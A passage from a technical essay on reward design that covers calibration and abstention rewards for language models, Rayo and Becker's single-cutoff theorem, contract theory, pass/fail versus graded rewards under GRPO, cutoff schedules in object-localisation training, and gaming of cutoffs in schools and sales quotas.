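| | Other | 50.8% | 49.3% | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| | Other | 65.5% | 65.6% | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Calibration improved in every comparison, with little loss of accuracy. But a calibration error of about 0.2 on unfamiliar data is still large, and the models sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. The binary models had also never been trained to state a confidence, so the comparison exaggerates the new reward's advantage. A separate classifier, trained to judge the first binary model's answers, had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. This is nearly as good as the new reward, but it requires running a second model.

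Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining. It had a calibration error of 0.31, but they measured this without letting the model abstain, so the result is weak evidence of how well it abstains.

### Whether models know their own chances

An incentive to report p is useful only if the model can estimate p. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 10% on the other half, but can't tell the two kinds apart. Its best policy is to state 50% every time, which gives a calibration error of zero. With a threshold of 0.75, it would abstain on everything, including the questions it usually gets right.

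A better test is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Damani and colleagues' main model gave the right answer higher confidence in 69% of random right-wrong pairs on HotpotQA, where chance is 50%. That is much less impressive than the model's calibration error of 0.03. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) targets this ranking directly. Its method finds the confidence threshold that meets a user's tolerance for errors across a set of questions, then rewards confidence scores on the correct side of that threshold.

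A model also has to apply the threshold it is given, and Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models mostly don't. Moon tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Some prompts stated only the scoring rule, and others added a line telling the model to reply with just its answer or "I abstain". The average abstention rates were:

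| Prompt | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the extra line changed behaviour a great deal, but changing the threshold had little effect. With the rule alone and a threshold of 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

Poor self-knowledge was only part of the problem. Moon also told the models the probability that a candidate answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it perfectly scores 1, they averaged 0.037. Two 14-billion-parameter models did better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but still barely changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

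Larger models respond more to the threshold. Four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose in a case study in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the hallucination paper. But according to Moon, at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

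Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B to imitate correct decisions at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. After training on four thresholds, it answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, which is a more sensible pattern. But when "Keep your reply to a few words" was added to the prompt, it answered 93% at 0.75. The same two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored better than always abstaining at 0.75, a threshold it had not trained on. These were imitation experiments, but Moon cites two reinforcement-learning studies in which a single model also responded weakly or not at all to the stated threshold or penalty.

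A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was correct, and used labelled examples to convert the probability of "yes" into a chance of being right. Keeping only answers above the threshold gave this result:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% |

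This guarantees that a stricter threshold never leads to more answers, but the method still depends on the confidence estimate. The labels here came from the same pool of questions as the test. When Moon instead took the labels from TriviaQA and applied the conversion to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the method answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than always abstaining.

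## When a single cutoff is the best possible reward

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) proves that, for one kind of agent, a designer who wants high scores can do no better than a single cutoff, even though a cutoff discards most of the detail in a score.

They wanted to explain why happiness depends so much on how people do compared with what they are used to. They treat natural selection as a designer, happiness as the reward it built, and a human forager as the agent. The forager knows things that could not be inborn, such as where the fruit is today and which branches will hold. An inborn instruction to climb the nearest tree would waste that knowledge, so the designer rewards the amount of fruit and lets the forager decide how to get it.

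### What the theorem assumes

The agent picks an action, and its output is

y = m + z,

where m is the expected output of that action and z is noise. The noise has the same distribution whatever the agent does. Its density has a single peak at zero and falls away on both sides, as a normal curve does.

The designer wants m to be high and chooses a reward V(y), which must lie between 0 and 1 because a brain can produce only so much pleasure or pain. The agent cannot rank two actions whose expected rewards differ by ε or less, so it picks at random among all the actions whose expected reward is within ε of the best. The designer doesn't know which action is best, but does know the agent's capability μ, the highest expected output the agent can reach.

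Let μ − d be the lowest expected output among the actions that the agent cannot distinguish from the best one. The designer's problem is to find the V that minimizes d, the undetected shortfall.

The bounds on rewards and the agent's blurred perception matter only in combination. Robson and Samuelson (2011), who build on this model in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, point out that a designer could squeeze any increasing reward into a narrow range without harm if the agent perceived every difference. And if rewards had no bounds, the designer could multiply them until every difference that mattered exceeded ε. With both limits, the reward can rise by at most 1 over the whole scale, and the designer has to decide where on the scale it should rise.

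### The proof

Write f(y) for the density of output under the best action, and g(y) for its density under the worst action that the agent mistakes for it, the one with expected output μ − d. The two actions differ in expected reward by

∫ V(y) · [f(y) − g(y)] dy.

The best reward must make this difference as large as possible. Suppose V gives the smallest possible d, so that the difference is exactly ε. If some other reward made the difference larger than ε, the agent would notice that the action at μ − d was worse. It would also notice this for every action below μ − d, since an increasing reward is lower on average when expected output is lower. The undetected shortfall would then be smaller than d, which contradicts the choice of V.

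To maximise the integral, we can treat each score y separately. Each contributes V(y) times (f(y) − g(y)), and V(y) can be anything from 0 to 1, so the integral is largest when V(y) is 1 wherever f(y) − g(y) is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The best reward is therefore 1 exactly where the score is more likely under the best action than under the worst action mistaken for it.

The curves f and g have the same single-peaked shape, but f peaks at μ and g is shifted slightly to the left, peaking at μ − d. They cross once, between the two peaks, and f is higher than g only above the crossing. The best reward is therefore a threshold reward with its cutoff at the crossing. As ε shrinks, so does d, and the cutoff moves to μ, the agent's own best expected output.

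If the noise is symmetric, an agent doing everything right passes only about half the time with this cutoff, depending on luck. Rayo and Becker accept this because the designer sees only the output, and a slightly worse action lowers it just as bad luck does.

### A worked example

Take the standing example with capability μ = 70, spread σ = 10 and normal noise, and suppose that the agent cannot notice differences in expected reward of ε = 0.05 or less. For a normal curve the crossing is halfway between the two means, at 70 − d/2. The pass rates of the two actions then differ by

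Φ(d/2σ) − Φ(−d/2σ) = 0.05,

which gives d = 1.25. Under the graded reward y/100, a drop of d points lowers the expected reward by d/100, so the agent overlooks anything up to 5 points. If it chooses evenly among the expected scores it cannot tell apart, it loses about 0.6 points on average under the cutoff and 2.5 under the graded reward.

| Reward | Undetected shortfall |
|---|---|
| Cutoff at 69.4 (the best one) | 1.25 |
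| Cutoff at 70 | 1.26 |
| Ramp from 0 at a score of 60 to 1 at 80 | 1.47 |
| Graded reward, y/100 | 5.0 |
| Capped reward, min(y, 70)/70 | 5.7 |

The cutoff works better because losing a point near 70 lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.04 under the cutoff but by only 0.01 under the graded reward. For small ε, the shortfall is about 2.5εσ with the cutoff and 100ε with the graded reward, so the cutoff's shortfall is smaller by a factor of 40/σ. That factor is 4 here, where the spread σ is 10, and would be 2 with a spread of 20.

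The ramp does nearly as well as the cutoff, even though it gives partial credit over 20 points. Most of the benefit comes from concentrating the rise in reward near the agent's capability. A designer who dislikes all-or-nothing rewards can therefore use a ramp and keep most of the gain. The ramp is also less sensitive to being misplaced.

### The same reward in contract theory

Economists derive the same shape for employers who cannot see how hard a worker tries. The worker is tempted to ease off because effort is unpleasant, so the employer wants a payment scheme in which easing off lowers the worker's expected pay as much as possible. If the payments have a floor and a ceiling, the integral above again determines the best scheme. Rayo and Becker describe the result as a statistical test. The employer starts from the hypothesis that the worker took the best action, then withholds the bonus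 whenever the likelihood ratio g(y)/f(y) is above one.

Suppose the mean score is 70 under the best action and 68.75 under the alternative. A score of 80 is then 14% more likely under the best action, and a score of 60 is 11% less likely. A score of 95 would be stronger evidence of effort than 80, but the employer cannot pay more for it because 80 already earns the maximum.

*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) studies a limit on payment that arises when no court will enforce the employer's promise of a bonus. The employer keeps the promise only while the relationship is worth more to it than the money it would save by breaking the promise, and this limits the size of the bonus. When effort is hidden, the best contract has just two levels of pay, with the higher one for performance above a cutoff.

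*Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices* (Innes, 1990) studies an entrepreneur who has taken an investor's money and can receive no less than zero and no more than the business's whole output, so the ceiling on pay rises with output. The best contract is "live or die", in which the entrepreneur keeps all of the output if it is above a cutoff and nothing if it is below. This is also a likelihood-ratio rule, but pay keeps rising with output after the jump at the cutoff.

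Innes's contract can also be gamed in practice. With a cutoff of 60, an entrepreneur whose business has produced 59 could secretly borrow 1 and keep the full 60. To remove the temptation, the contract can require that the amount the investor receives never falls when output rises. The best contract is then ordinary debt, in which the investor takes everything up to a fixed amount and the entrepreneur keeps the rest. Under debt, the entrepreneur's reward no longer jumps at a cutoff, so the case for a one-step reward depends on the agent being unable to fake the output needed to reach it.

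### How much depends on each premise

The proof's single-peak requirement matters less than it seems, because some single cutoff does at least as well as any reward that never falls as the score rises, whatever the shape of the noise. Any such reward is a weighted average of threshold rewards with different cutoffs, which is the idea behind TailRL. The gap it creates between two actions is therefore a weighted average of the gaps those cutoffs create, and the largest of those gaps is at least as big as the average.

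The shape of the score distribution does affect where the cutoff should go. If a worse action lowers all scores slightly, the best cutoff is where scores are densest, which may not be at the mean. Suppose a program scores about 80 on four runs in five and about 30 on the fifth, when part of it crashes, with a spread of 5 around each figure. The mean is 70, but few runs score near it. Each point lost to a slightly worse action reduces expected reward by 0.064 with a cutoff at 80, but by only 0.009 with a cutoff at 70. If a worse action instead makes the program crash more often, a cutoff near 55 is best because it separates crashes from working runs.

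This second case breaks the assumption that every action has the same noise, as does any choice between safe and risky strategies. *Initiative* (2025) shows how the best contract changes when workers can choose riskier projects. Low output suggests that the worker made little effort, but also that they took a risk, which the employer wants to encourage, so the employer punishes low output less harshly. Middling output earns less than it otherwise would, and high output earns a lot. If the safe project is appealing enough, pay can even fall as output rises over part of the scale.

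The likelihood-ratio rule explains that strange result. Suppose the best strategy is bold, with mean 70 and spread 15, and the agent might confuse it with a timid strategy with mean 68 and spread 10. Scores above 79 are likelier under the bold strategy, but so are scores below 54. Rewarding both ranges would separate the two strategies best, but it would be absurd in practice, since the agent could fail on purpose. Rayo and Becker avoid this by assuming that the agent can throw output away, which restricts the designer to rewards that never fall as output rises. Among those, the best is still a single cutoff, at 79. The bold strategy's chance of passing is then 0.14 higher than the timid one's, compared with 0.08 higher for a cutoff at 70.

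Barron and colleagues showed that an agent that can gamble after seeing its work turns a cutoff at 70 into the capped reward min(y, 70)/70. In the table above, this raises the undetected shortfall from 1.26 points to 5.7, which is worse than under the plain graded reward.

#### Bounds and costs

Bounds on reward are well founded for brains. Robson and Samuelson cite experiments in which neurons in the brain's pleasure centres fire faster as electrical stimulation increases, but only up to a point. For software, the range of the reward is a convention, and a trainer can multiply it by ten. The theorem then applies only if whatever blurs the agent's perception grows along with the reward.

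If only the lower bound is removed, a cutoff is still useful, but its position changes. Near a score of 40, three spreads below the mean, the normal curve is 90 times lower than at its peak. A penalty of 90 for scoring below 40 therefore deters a small shortfall as strongly as a bonus of 1 for reaching 70, but a competent agent incurs it only about once in 740 attempts. *Incentives between Firms and Within* describes a similar result from 1974, when the economist James Mirrlees showed that a step contract can beat the best linear one if workers dislike risk. The worker's pay hardly ever varies, yet the threat keeps effort high. The scheme relies on the tail of the noise distribution, which designers usually know least about.

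Rayo and Becker also consider a reward that is costly to move away from a resting level V₀, as blood sugar is harmful when it goes too high or too low. If the cost is |V − V₀|ⁿ/n and the noise is a standard normal, the best reward for an output above μ is

V − V₀ = (y − μ)^(1/(n − 1)),

with the mirror image below μ. For n = 2 this is a straight line. For n = 4 it is an S-shaped curve, steep at μ and flatter further out, and as n grows the curve approaches a step. So the theorem describes an extreme case, in which any reward within the bounds is free and any reward beyond them is impossible.

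#### What the designer and the agent know

Rayo and Becker note that the designer can concentrate the reward's whole rise at one point only because it knows what the agent can produce. If the agent knew more than the designer about what it could produce, it might know in advance that the cutoff was too easy or too hard, and the designer would do better to spread the rise over a wider range. Robson and Samuelson's model has a milder version of this problem. The agent makes two choices in a row, and the designer sees the result of the first but not the choice itself. The best reward is still 0 below one level and 1 above another, but the theorem doesn't determine its shape in between. The two levels converge as the agent's errors in the first choice shrink.

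A simple bonus can be optimal even when ability is private. *On the Optimality of One Size Fits all Contracts* (2012) presents a model in which the employer knows neither a worker's ability nor their effort and cannot charge them for failure. The best menu of contracts contains only one, which offers everyone the same bonus. This is best for the employer across the whole workforce, but it does not necessarily give each worker a strong incentive. The theorem's cutoff is designed to give a strong incentive to one agent whose ability is known.

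The theorem also assumes that the agent can compare all its actions at once. A learner that improves in small steps gets little guidance from a distant cutoff. If the cutoff is 70 and the learner raises its expected score from 40 to 46, its expected reward rises by 0.007, far less than the smallest difference it can notice, 0.05. With a reward of y/100, the same improvement raises its expected reward by 0.06.

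### When the limit is the number of samples

In the theorem, ε is a fixed amount that does not depend on how much the reward varies between attempts. For an agent that learns by trial and error, the smallest shortfall it can detect does depend on that variation. The agent averages the rewards from N attempts at an action, and the standard error of that average is the reward's standard deviation divided by √N. To detect a shortfall, the agent needs a change in expected reward that is large compared with this error.

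| Reward | Change in expected reward per point | Standard deviation of the reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 70 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.080 |
| Graded, y/100 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

By this measure the graded reward is better, because the cutoff makes the expected reward four times as steep but individual rewards five times as variable.

The square of the ratio is the information that one attempt carries about the mean, in the sense that the number of attempts needed is inversely proportional to it. With a cutoff at the mean and normal noise, the expected reward changes by 1/(σ√(2π)) per point and the standard deviation is 1/2, so the information is

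(1/(σ√(2π)))² ÷ (1/4) = (2/π) · (1/σ²).

An exactly recorded, normally distributed score carries 1/σ² of information, and no function of the score can carry more. A cutoff at the mean therefore keeps 2/π of the information, about 64%, and a cutoff anywhere else keeps less. To detect a 2-point shortfall at two standard errors, an agent needs about 200 attempts at each action if it sees the scores and about 314 if it sees only passes and fails.

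This does not contradict Rayo and Becker, because the two calculations describe different agents. Their agent in effect knows the expected reward of each action exactly and then blurs small differences by a fixed amount. The variability of single rewards does not affect it, so only steepness helps. For the sampling agent, that variability is the only difficulty. Rayo and Becker's formula for penalized rewards is consistent with this. With n = 2, the designer is penalized for the squared departure of the reward from its resting level, and the best reward becomes a straight line.

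A single model can include both cases. Suppose the agent reads each reward with a random error of standard deviation τ, added after the grader computes the reward. This error increases the reward's variance by τ² under either scheme. With no error, the cutoff has 64% of the graded reward's information. At τ = 0.08 the two rewards have equal information, and at τ = 0.3 the cutoff has 4.7 times as much, because the error obscures the small differences between graded rewards but not the difference between 0 and 1. An error in the score itself has no such effect, because it enters before the cutoff and so increases σ for both rewards.

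A computer that trains a language model stores each reward almost exactly, so the relevant limit is the number of samples. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes its update proportional to the ratio in the table. If scores within a group are normally distributed, as assumed here, the graded reward pushes the expected score up 25% harder than a perfectly placed cutoff would. Rayo and Becker's theorem is therefore a poor argument for pass/fail rewards when a trustworthy score is available. DeepSeek gave a better argument, that the available graded scores may not be trustworthy.

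The figure of 64% is specific to normal noise. Under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, a cutoff at the mean keeps all the information, while averaging the raw scores keeps only half. Averaging does worse because one extreme score can shift the average a long way, whereas with a cutoff it changes only one pass/fail result.

### Rewards that differ from the designer's goal

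The best reward depends on the agent's limitation, even when the task and the goal stay the same. Rayo and Becker's designer wants as much output as possible, but when the agent has blurred perception, the best reward gives nothing extra for output beyond the cutoff. If the agent's limitation is limited sampling instead, the best reward is again a straight line.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), state this as a general problem. Let F(h) be the designer's score for an agent's whole history h, and let the agent learn from a reward R in an environment drawn at random from some set. The optimal reward is

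R* = the R that maximises E[F(h)].

The agent maximises R, while the designer judges R only by the F that results. F itself is one of many possible choices for R.

The experiment used a simulated 6-by-6 grid with a food box in each of two corners. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it right after opening the box. An open box had a 10% chance of closing again at each step. The designer's score was the number of meals, and the agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps.

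The researchers simulated 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave the agent some reward for opening a box, as well as for eating. During the half of its life without food, an agent with this reward function learned to find and open the boxes, so it was ready when food appeared. It then ran back and forth between the two boxes. The best reward function based on meals alone produced an agent that mostly stayed by one box, waiting for it to close.

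The size of the extra credit mattered. Some other rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents ate less, much like the agents in Booth and colleagues' world that never stopped drinking. The best reward came from a huge search in one tiny world, so it is evidence that rewards better than the true goal exist, but not that a designer could easily find one.

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) shows that only a limited agent can benefit from a substitute reward, since an agent with no limits already does as well as possible by pursuing the designer's goal directly. Similarly, Rayo and Becker remark that if ε were zero, every increasing reward would lead their agent to the best action. If the designer's own goal is among the candidate rewards, the optimal reward can't do worse than that goal, but this guarantee doesn't cover how hard that reward is to find.

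The limit can simply be a short lifetime. In another of Sorg's grid worlds, an agent can eat worms, each worth 0.04 to the designer, or carry a worm past some barriers to catch a fish worth 1. Fishing yields far more value, but the agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn it. Sorg kept the designer's values fixed and searched for the best reward for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes up to 25,000 steps, the best reward produced an agent that ate almost only worms, and from 26,000 steps it produced one that fished.

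Sorg matched other rewards to other weaknesses. An agent that can plan only a few moves ahead may do better with a bonus for actions it has not tried recently, because the bonus keeps it moving towards food beyond its planning range. An agent with a poor model of part of its world may do better with a penalty for going there. In each case the designer needs to know the agent's weakness as well as the task's requirements, just as Rayo and Becker's designer needs to know μ to place the cutoff.

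## What happens when the cutoff is too high or too low

Rayo and Becker's best reward has its cutoff at the agent's capability, so a designer who misjudges that capability sets the cutoff too high or too low. How much harm this does depends on the size and direction of the error, and on whether the agent overlooks small differences in reward or has to learn them from samples.

### When the agent overlooks small differences

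Take the agent from the worked example, with capability 70 and spread 10, which can't notice a difference in expected reward of 0.05 or less. Its undetected shortfall d is the drop in expected score that lowers its pass rate by exactly 0.05:

Φ((70 − c)/10) − Φ((70 − d − c)/10) = 0.05.

With the cutoff at 60, the agent passes 84.1% of the time at its best. With an expected score of 68.1, a shortfall of 1.9 points, it would pass 79.1% of the time. The table gives the shortfall for other cutoffs, and its last column applies to an agent that learns from samples.

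| Cutoff | Error | Best pass rate | Undetected shortfall | Attempts needed, relative to exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 spreads too low | 99.9% | 13.7 | 69 |
| 50 | 2 spreads too low | 97.7% | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| 60 | 1 spread too low | 84.1% | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 70 | None | 50.0% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 80 | 1 spread too high | 15.9% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 90 | 2 spreads too high | 2.3% | No limit | 7.6 |
| 100 | 3 spreads too high | 0.1% | No limit | 69 |

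Setting the cutoff one spread too high or too low does little harm. The graded reward y/100 leaves a shortfall of 5 points, and every cutoff from 51 to 84 leaves a smaller one, so the designer only needs a rough estimate of the agent's capability.

Setting the cutoff much too high does far more harm than setting it much too low. When the cutoff is too low, the agent's work can get worse at first with little loss of reward, but each lost point reduces the reward more as the expected score falls towards the cutoff. The decline therefore stops about 1.6 spreads above the cutoff, where the pass rate is about 95%. With the cutoff at 40, the agent may settle for an expected score of 56.

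When the cutoff is too high, the agent moves further from it as its score drops, and each lost point lowers its pass rate by less. With a cutoff of 90, the agent passes 2.3% of the time at its best and never at its worst. That difference is less than 5 percentage points, so the agent can't distinguish its best action from doing nothing. The agent's score can slip by up to 6.2 points with a cutoff of 85, but raising the cutoff to 87 is enough to remove that limit.

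The breaking point is the cutoff at which the best action's pass rate equals ε, so it is higher for an agent with a smaller ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent could still detect a drop of 2.4 points when the cutoff is 90, but it could not detect a drop of any size at 94. A cutoff that is too high also favors actions whose scores vary widely, and when real passes are this rare, a few false passes can make up most of the reward.

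### When the agent learns from samples

An agent that estimates expected rewards by trying things repeatedly has a different problem. Write u = (μ − c)/σ for the distance between its expected score and the cutoff, in spreads, and φ(u) for the height of the standard normal curve at u. One extra point of expected score changes the pass rate p by φ(u)/σ, and the variance of a single reward is p(1 − p). To learn as much as it would from exact scores, the agent therefore needs

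p(1 − p)/φ(u)²

times as many attempts. At u = 0 this is π/2, the inverse of the 2/π found earlier. The formula gives the same number for u and −u, because changing the sign only swaps passes with fails. An agent that nearly always passes learns as much from its rare failures as one that nearly always fails learns from its rare passes.

Detecting a 2-point shortfall takes about 200 attempts per action with exact scores and 314 with a cutoff at 70. It takes roughly 460 with the cutoff at 60 or 80, roughly 1,500 at 50 or 90, and more than 10,000 at 40 or 100. More attempts always help, but a cutoff that is off by three spreads of error, as at 40 or 100, would require far too many for most training runs.

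### Which view fits which agent

The first view suits an agent that already roughly knows the reward for each option, such as a person deciding how hard to work. The second suits a language model trained with GRPO, which is limited by its number of samples.

For such a learner, the relevant distance is between the cutoff and its *current* expected score, which changes during training. In large groups, GRPO's push on the expected score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number in the table's last column. The next table shows that push for a model with a spread of 10 as its expected score rises from 50 to 90. A value of 1 is the push from exact scores.

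| Current expected score | Cutoff fixed at 50 | Cutoff fixed at 90 | Cutoff kept at the current score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 70 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The symmetry between low and high cutoffs holds at any one moment but not over a whole run. With a low cutoff, the model learns quickly at first, but the training signal then fades, leaving a model that reliably does mediocre work. A high cutoff would be excellent late in training, but the model may never get that far.

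Small groups make the high cutoff worse, because most of them contain no pass. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles where the right action was rare, and found that each run learned it everywhere or not at all. A run had an even chance of learning it when it could expect about 35 groups in which the right action won. If that number applied to the model above, starting at 50 with groups of 8, an even chance would require about 210 groups with a cutoff at 70 and about 138,000 with a cutoff at 90. The figure of 35 changes with the learning rate, the model's size and other settings, so these estimates only give a sense of scale.

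### Cutting image overlap at 0.5 and 0.75

Drawing boxes around objects is a convenient test because a trainer can set the cutoff at any level of overlap with the correct box and still measure the full score afterwards. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained an image network to draw one box around the main object in a photograph. The network picks the box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height from 50 values each, which allows 6.25 million different boxes.

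They trained one version on the overlap itself, using TailRL. Two others got pass/fail rewards with cutoffs at 0.5 and 0.75, using MaxRL, the binary form of TailRL. All other settings were the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward. The results are the approximate shares of unseen photographs on which each version's preferred box exceeded three levels of overlap:

| Training reward | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
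|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Cutoff at 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Overlap itself | 78% | 63% | 39% |

All three versions found the object about equally often, but they differed in how tightly they drew the box. Of the boxes that scored above 0.5, only 38% from the version trained at that cutoff also scored above 0.75, compared with 81% for the other two. The version trained with the stricter cutoff did no worse at 0.5 and matched the continuous-reward version at 0.75, but fell behind it above that level.

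Ramasubramanian and colleagues repeated the comparison with four group sizes. At the stricter levels, the version trained on the overlap kept improving as the groups got larger, while the pass/fail versions levelled off. If a thousand boxes all earn 1, the network gets no information about which is best.

The normal-curve example understates this problem because it holds the spread at 10. In that example, an agent above a low cutoff still gains a little by aiming higher, since random variation makes some of its attempts fail. A network can eliminate that variation instead. Once it draws a box with an overlap of 0.55 every time, it always passes and gains nothing by drawing a better one.

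The experiment provides little evidence about cutoffs that are too high, since the network could learn from both cutoffs tested. A cutoff at 0.9, which even the best version cleared on only 39% of photographs, would have been a harder test. The experiment also doesn't show that a continuous reward is enough without a good algorithm. GRPO and RLOO also trained on the overlap, a continuous reward, with 1,024 boxes per photograph, but they cleared 0.5 less often than TailRL did with a pass/fail reward and 16 boxes.

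### Choosing and moving cutoffs in training runs

*OPERA* (2026) describes an agent that finds the object a sentence refers to in a video and outlines it. A cutoff of 0.5, the loose one for photographs, worked best of the three tested here. With a cutoff of 0.3, the agent's average training reward reached about 0.75, but it scored only 26.7 out of 100 on the standard measure of how well the outlines fit. With 0.5, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.80 and the score reached 53.3. The best and worst cutoffs were 32.3 points apart, a bigger difference than any other GRPO setting made.

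The loose cutoff gave full reward to boxes that were much too large. A team watching only the reward would have missed this, because the two runs ended 0.05 apart in reward while one outlined objects twice as well as the other. The training reward is the pass rate at the chosen cutoff, and a low cutoff is easy to pass. A team can catch the mistake by measuring the full score, or at least the pass rate at a stricter cutoff, during training.

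*One RL to See Them All* (2025) compares fixed and moving cutoffs on a 7-billion-parameter model that locates objects in images. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model learned quickly but later got worse. With 0.99, its boxes were more precise but learning was much slower, because so few early attempts passed. The table of GRPO's push shows a similar pattern, but without the decline. A fading signal would explain why the model stopped improving at the 0.5 cutoff, but not why it got worse.

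The developers attribute this to drift. Late in the run, the model's boxes often moved between several coarse positions that earned similar rewards. They base this explanation on individual examples rather than a measurement, but it fits what happens when many answers pass. The reward then doesn't favor the most accurate answer, and noise can move the model away from it.

Their solution was to use a cutoff of 0.85 for the first 10% of training, 0.95 for the next 15% and 0.99 for the rest. This learned early and stayed precise. Two other schedules did less well:

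| Schedule | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.85 | Levelled off, because the final cutoff was too loose |
| 0.85, then 0.95, then 0.99 | Learned early and became precise |
| 0.9, then 0.95, then 0.99 | Learned slowly at first, because too few attempts passed |

The second and third schedules differ only by 0.05 in their first stage, yet the developers saw a difference in early learning. A schedule therefore requires several correct choices instead of one, including how long each stage lasts. If a model learns more slowly than expected, the next cutoff will be too high for it.

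*MedLoc-R1* (2026) adjusts the cutoff to the model's progress instead. It trains a model to find regions in medical images, where a fixed cutoff made passes too rare to learn from. The method tracks performance over a sliding window of recent training and tightens the cutoff as performance improves, so a model that improves slowly keeps the easier cutoff for longer.

A cutoff can also be right for some items in a batch and wrong for others. An error of 10 pixels hardly matters for a box around a bus, but it can make a box miss most of a door handle. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a model to locate parts of objects, scales the tolerance to the size of the part. Each box coordinate may be off by up to 10% of the correct box's diagonal, with a minimum tolerance of 3 pixels and a maximum of 10. A part with a 50-pixel diagonal therefore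 gets a tolerance of 5 pixels. This adjusts for differences in size, but it wouldn't help with a part that is hard to find because it is blurred or hidden.

Some trainers deliberately set the cutoff higher in training than in testing. *Active Object Localization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes an agent that moves and reshapes a box step by step, then declares that it has found the object. The standard test counts an overlap of 0.5 as a find, but the agent earned its final reward only for 0.6 or more, to encourage better boxes. The agent could still learn with the stricter cutoff because it also earned or lost reward at every step as the overlap rose or fell, which guided it towards the object before it had ever passed.

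The usual cutoff for a program is passing every test, and the easier alternative is partial credit for passing some. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Li and colleagues found that partial credit sped up the early stages of GRPO training but didn't reliably raise the final pass rate. An easier reward at the start may therefore save time without producing a better model. The object-locating model gained both precision and speed from its schedule, but it was compared with fixed cutoffs that were far too loose or far too strict.

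A simpler alternative to all of these schedules is to use the score itself as the reward. In the table of GRPO's push, exact scores would have a value of 1 in every row, higher than even a cutoff that follows the model perfectly. That calculation assumes that the scores are normally distributed and the measure is trustworthy. Overlap with a correct box is a trustworthy measure, so a team training on such a task should at least try the plain score before tuning a schedule.

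### Schools and sales quotas

Economists have studied how people respond to cutoffs that are too high or too low. In schools, a single proficiency standard is too high for some pupils and too low for others. Suppose the standard is 70, each pupil's score has a spread of 10, and extra teaching raises a pupil's expected score by 5 points. A pupil who goes from 67.5 to 72.5 becomes 20 percentage points more likely to pass. For a pupil who goes from 45 to 50, or from 90 to 95, the gain is less than 2 percentage points. A school that wants more passes should spend its time on the pupil near the standard.

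Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied two reforms that held Chicago schools to proficiency standards, a local one in 1996 and the national No Child Left Behind law in 2002. Both led to noteworthy gains in reading and mathematics for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the weakest. The standards differed between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers moved their attention towards pupils near the current standard. This points to the cutoff as the cause, rather than the weakest pupils simply being harder to help.

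Harikesh Nair and Sanjog Misra modelled every sales agent at a large contact lens manufacturer that set sales quotas (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2011). Agents who saw that this cutoff was out of reach had a reason to put off work until the next period. The company then dropped its quotas, and revenue rose by 9%, or about $1 million a month, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This was one company with one pay plan, so the size of the gain may not be typical.

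Workers can also move sales to the period when those sales earn them the most. Manufacturers tend to sell more at the end of their fiscal year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a software vendor whose commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more. Salespeople accepted much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would earn them more, which cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

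A commenter on The Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014), who had 25 years in the industry, objected that end-of-quarter discounts come mainly from managers pressing for deals. But Larkin reports that prices fell in the quarters when a particular salesperson stood to gain, which pressure on a whole sales force would not easily explain. Managers probably still had some part in the discounts, since the commenter also says that salespeople can rarely approve discounts above 30% on their own.

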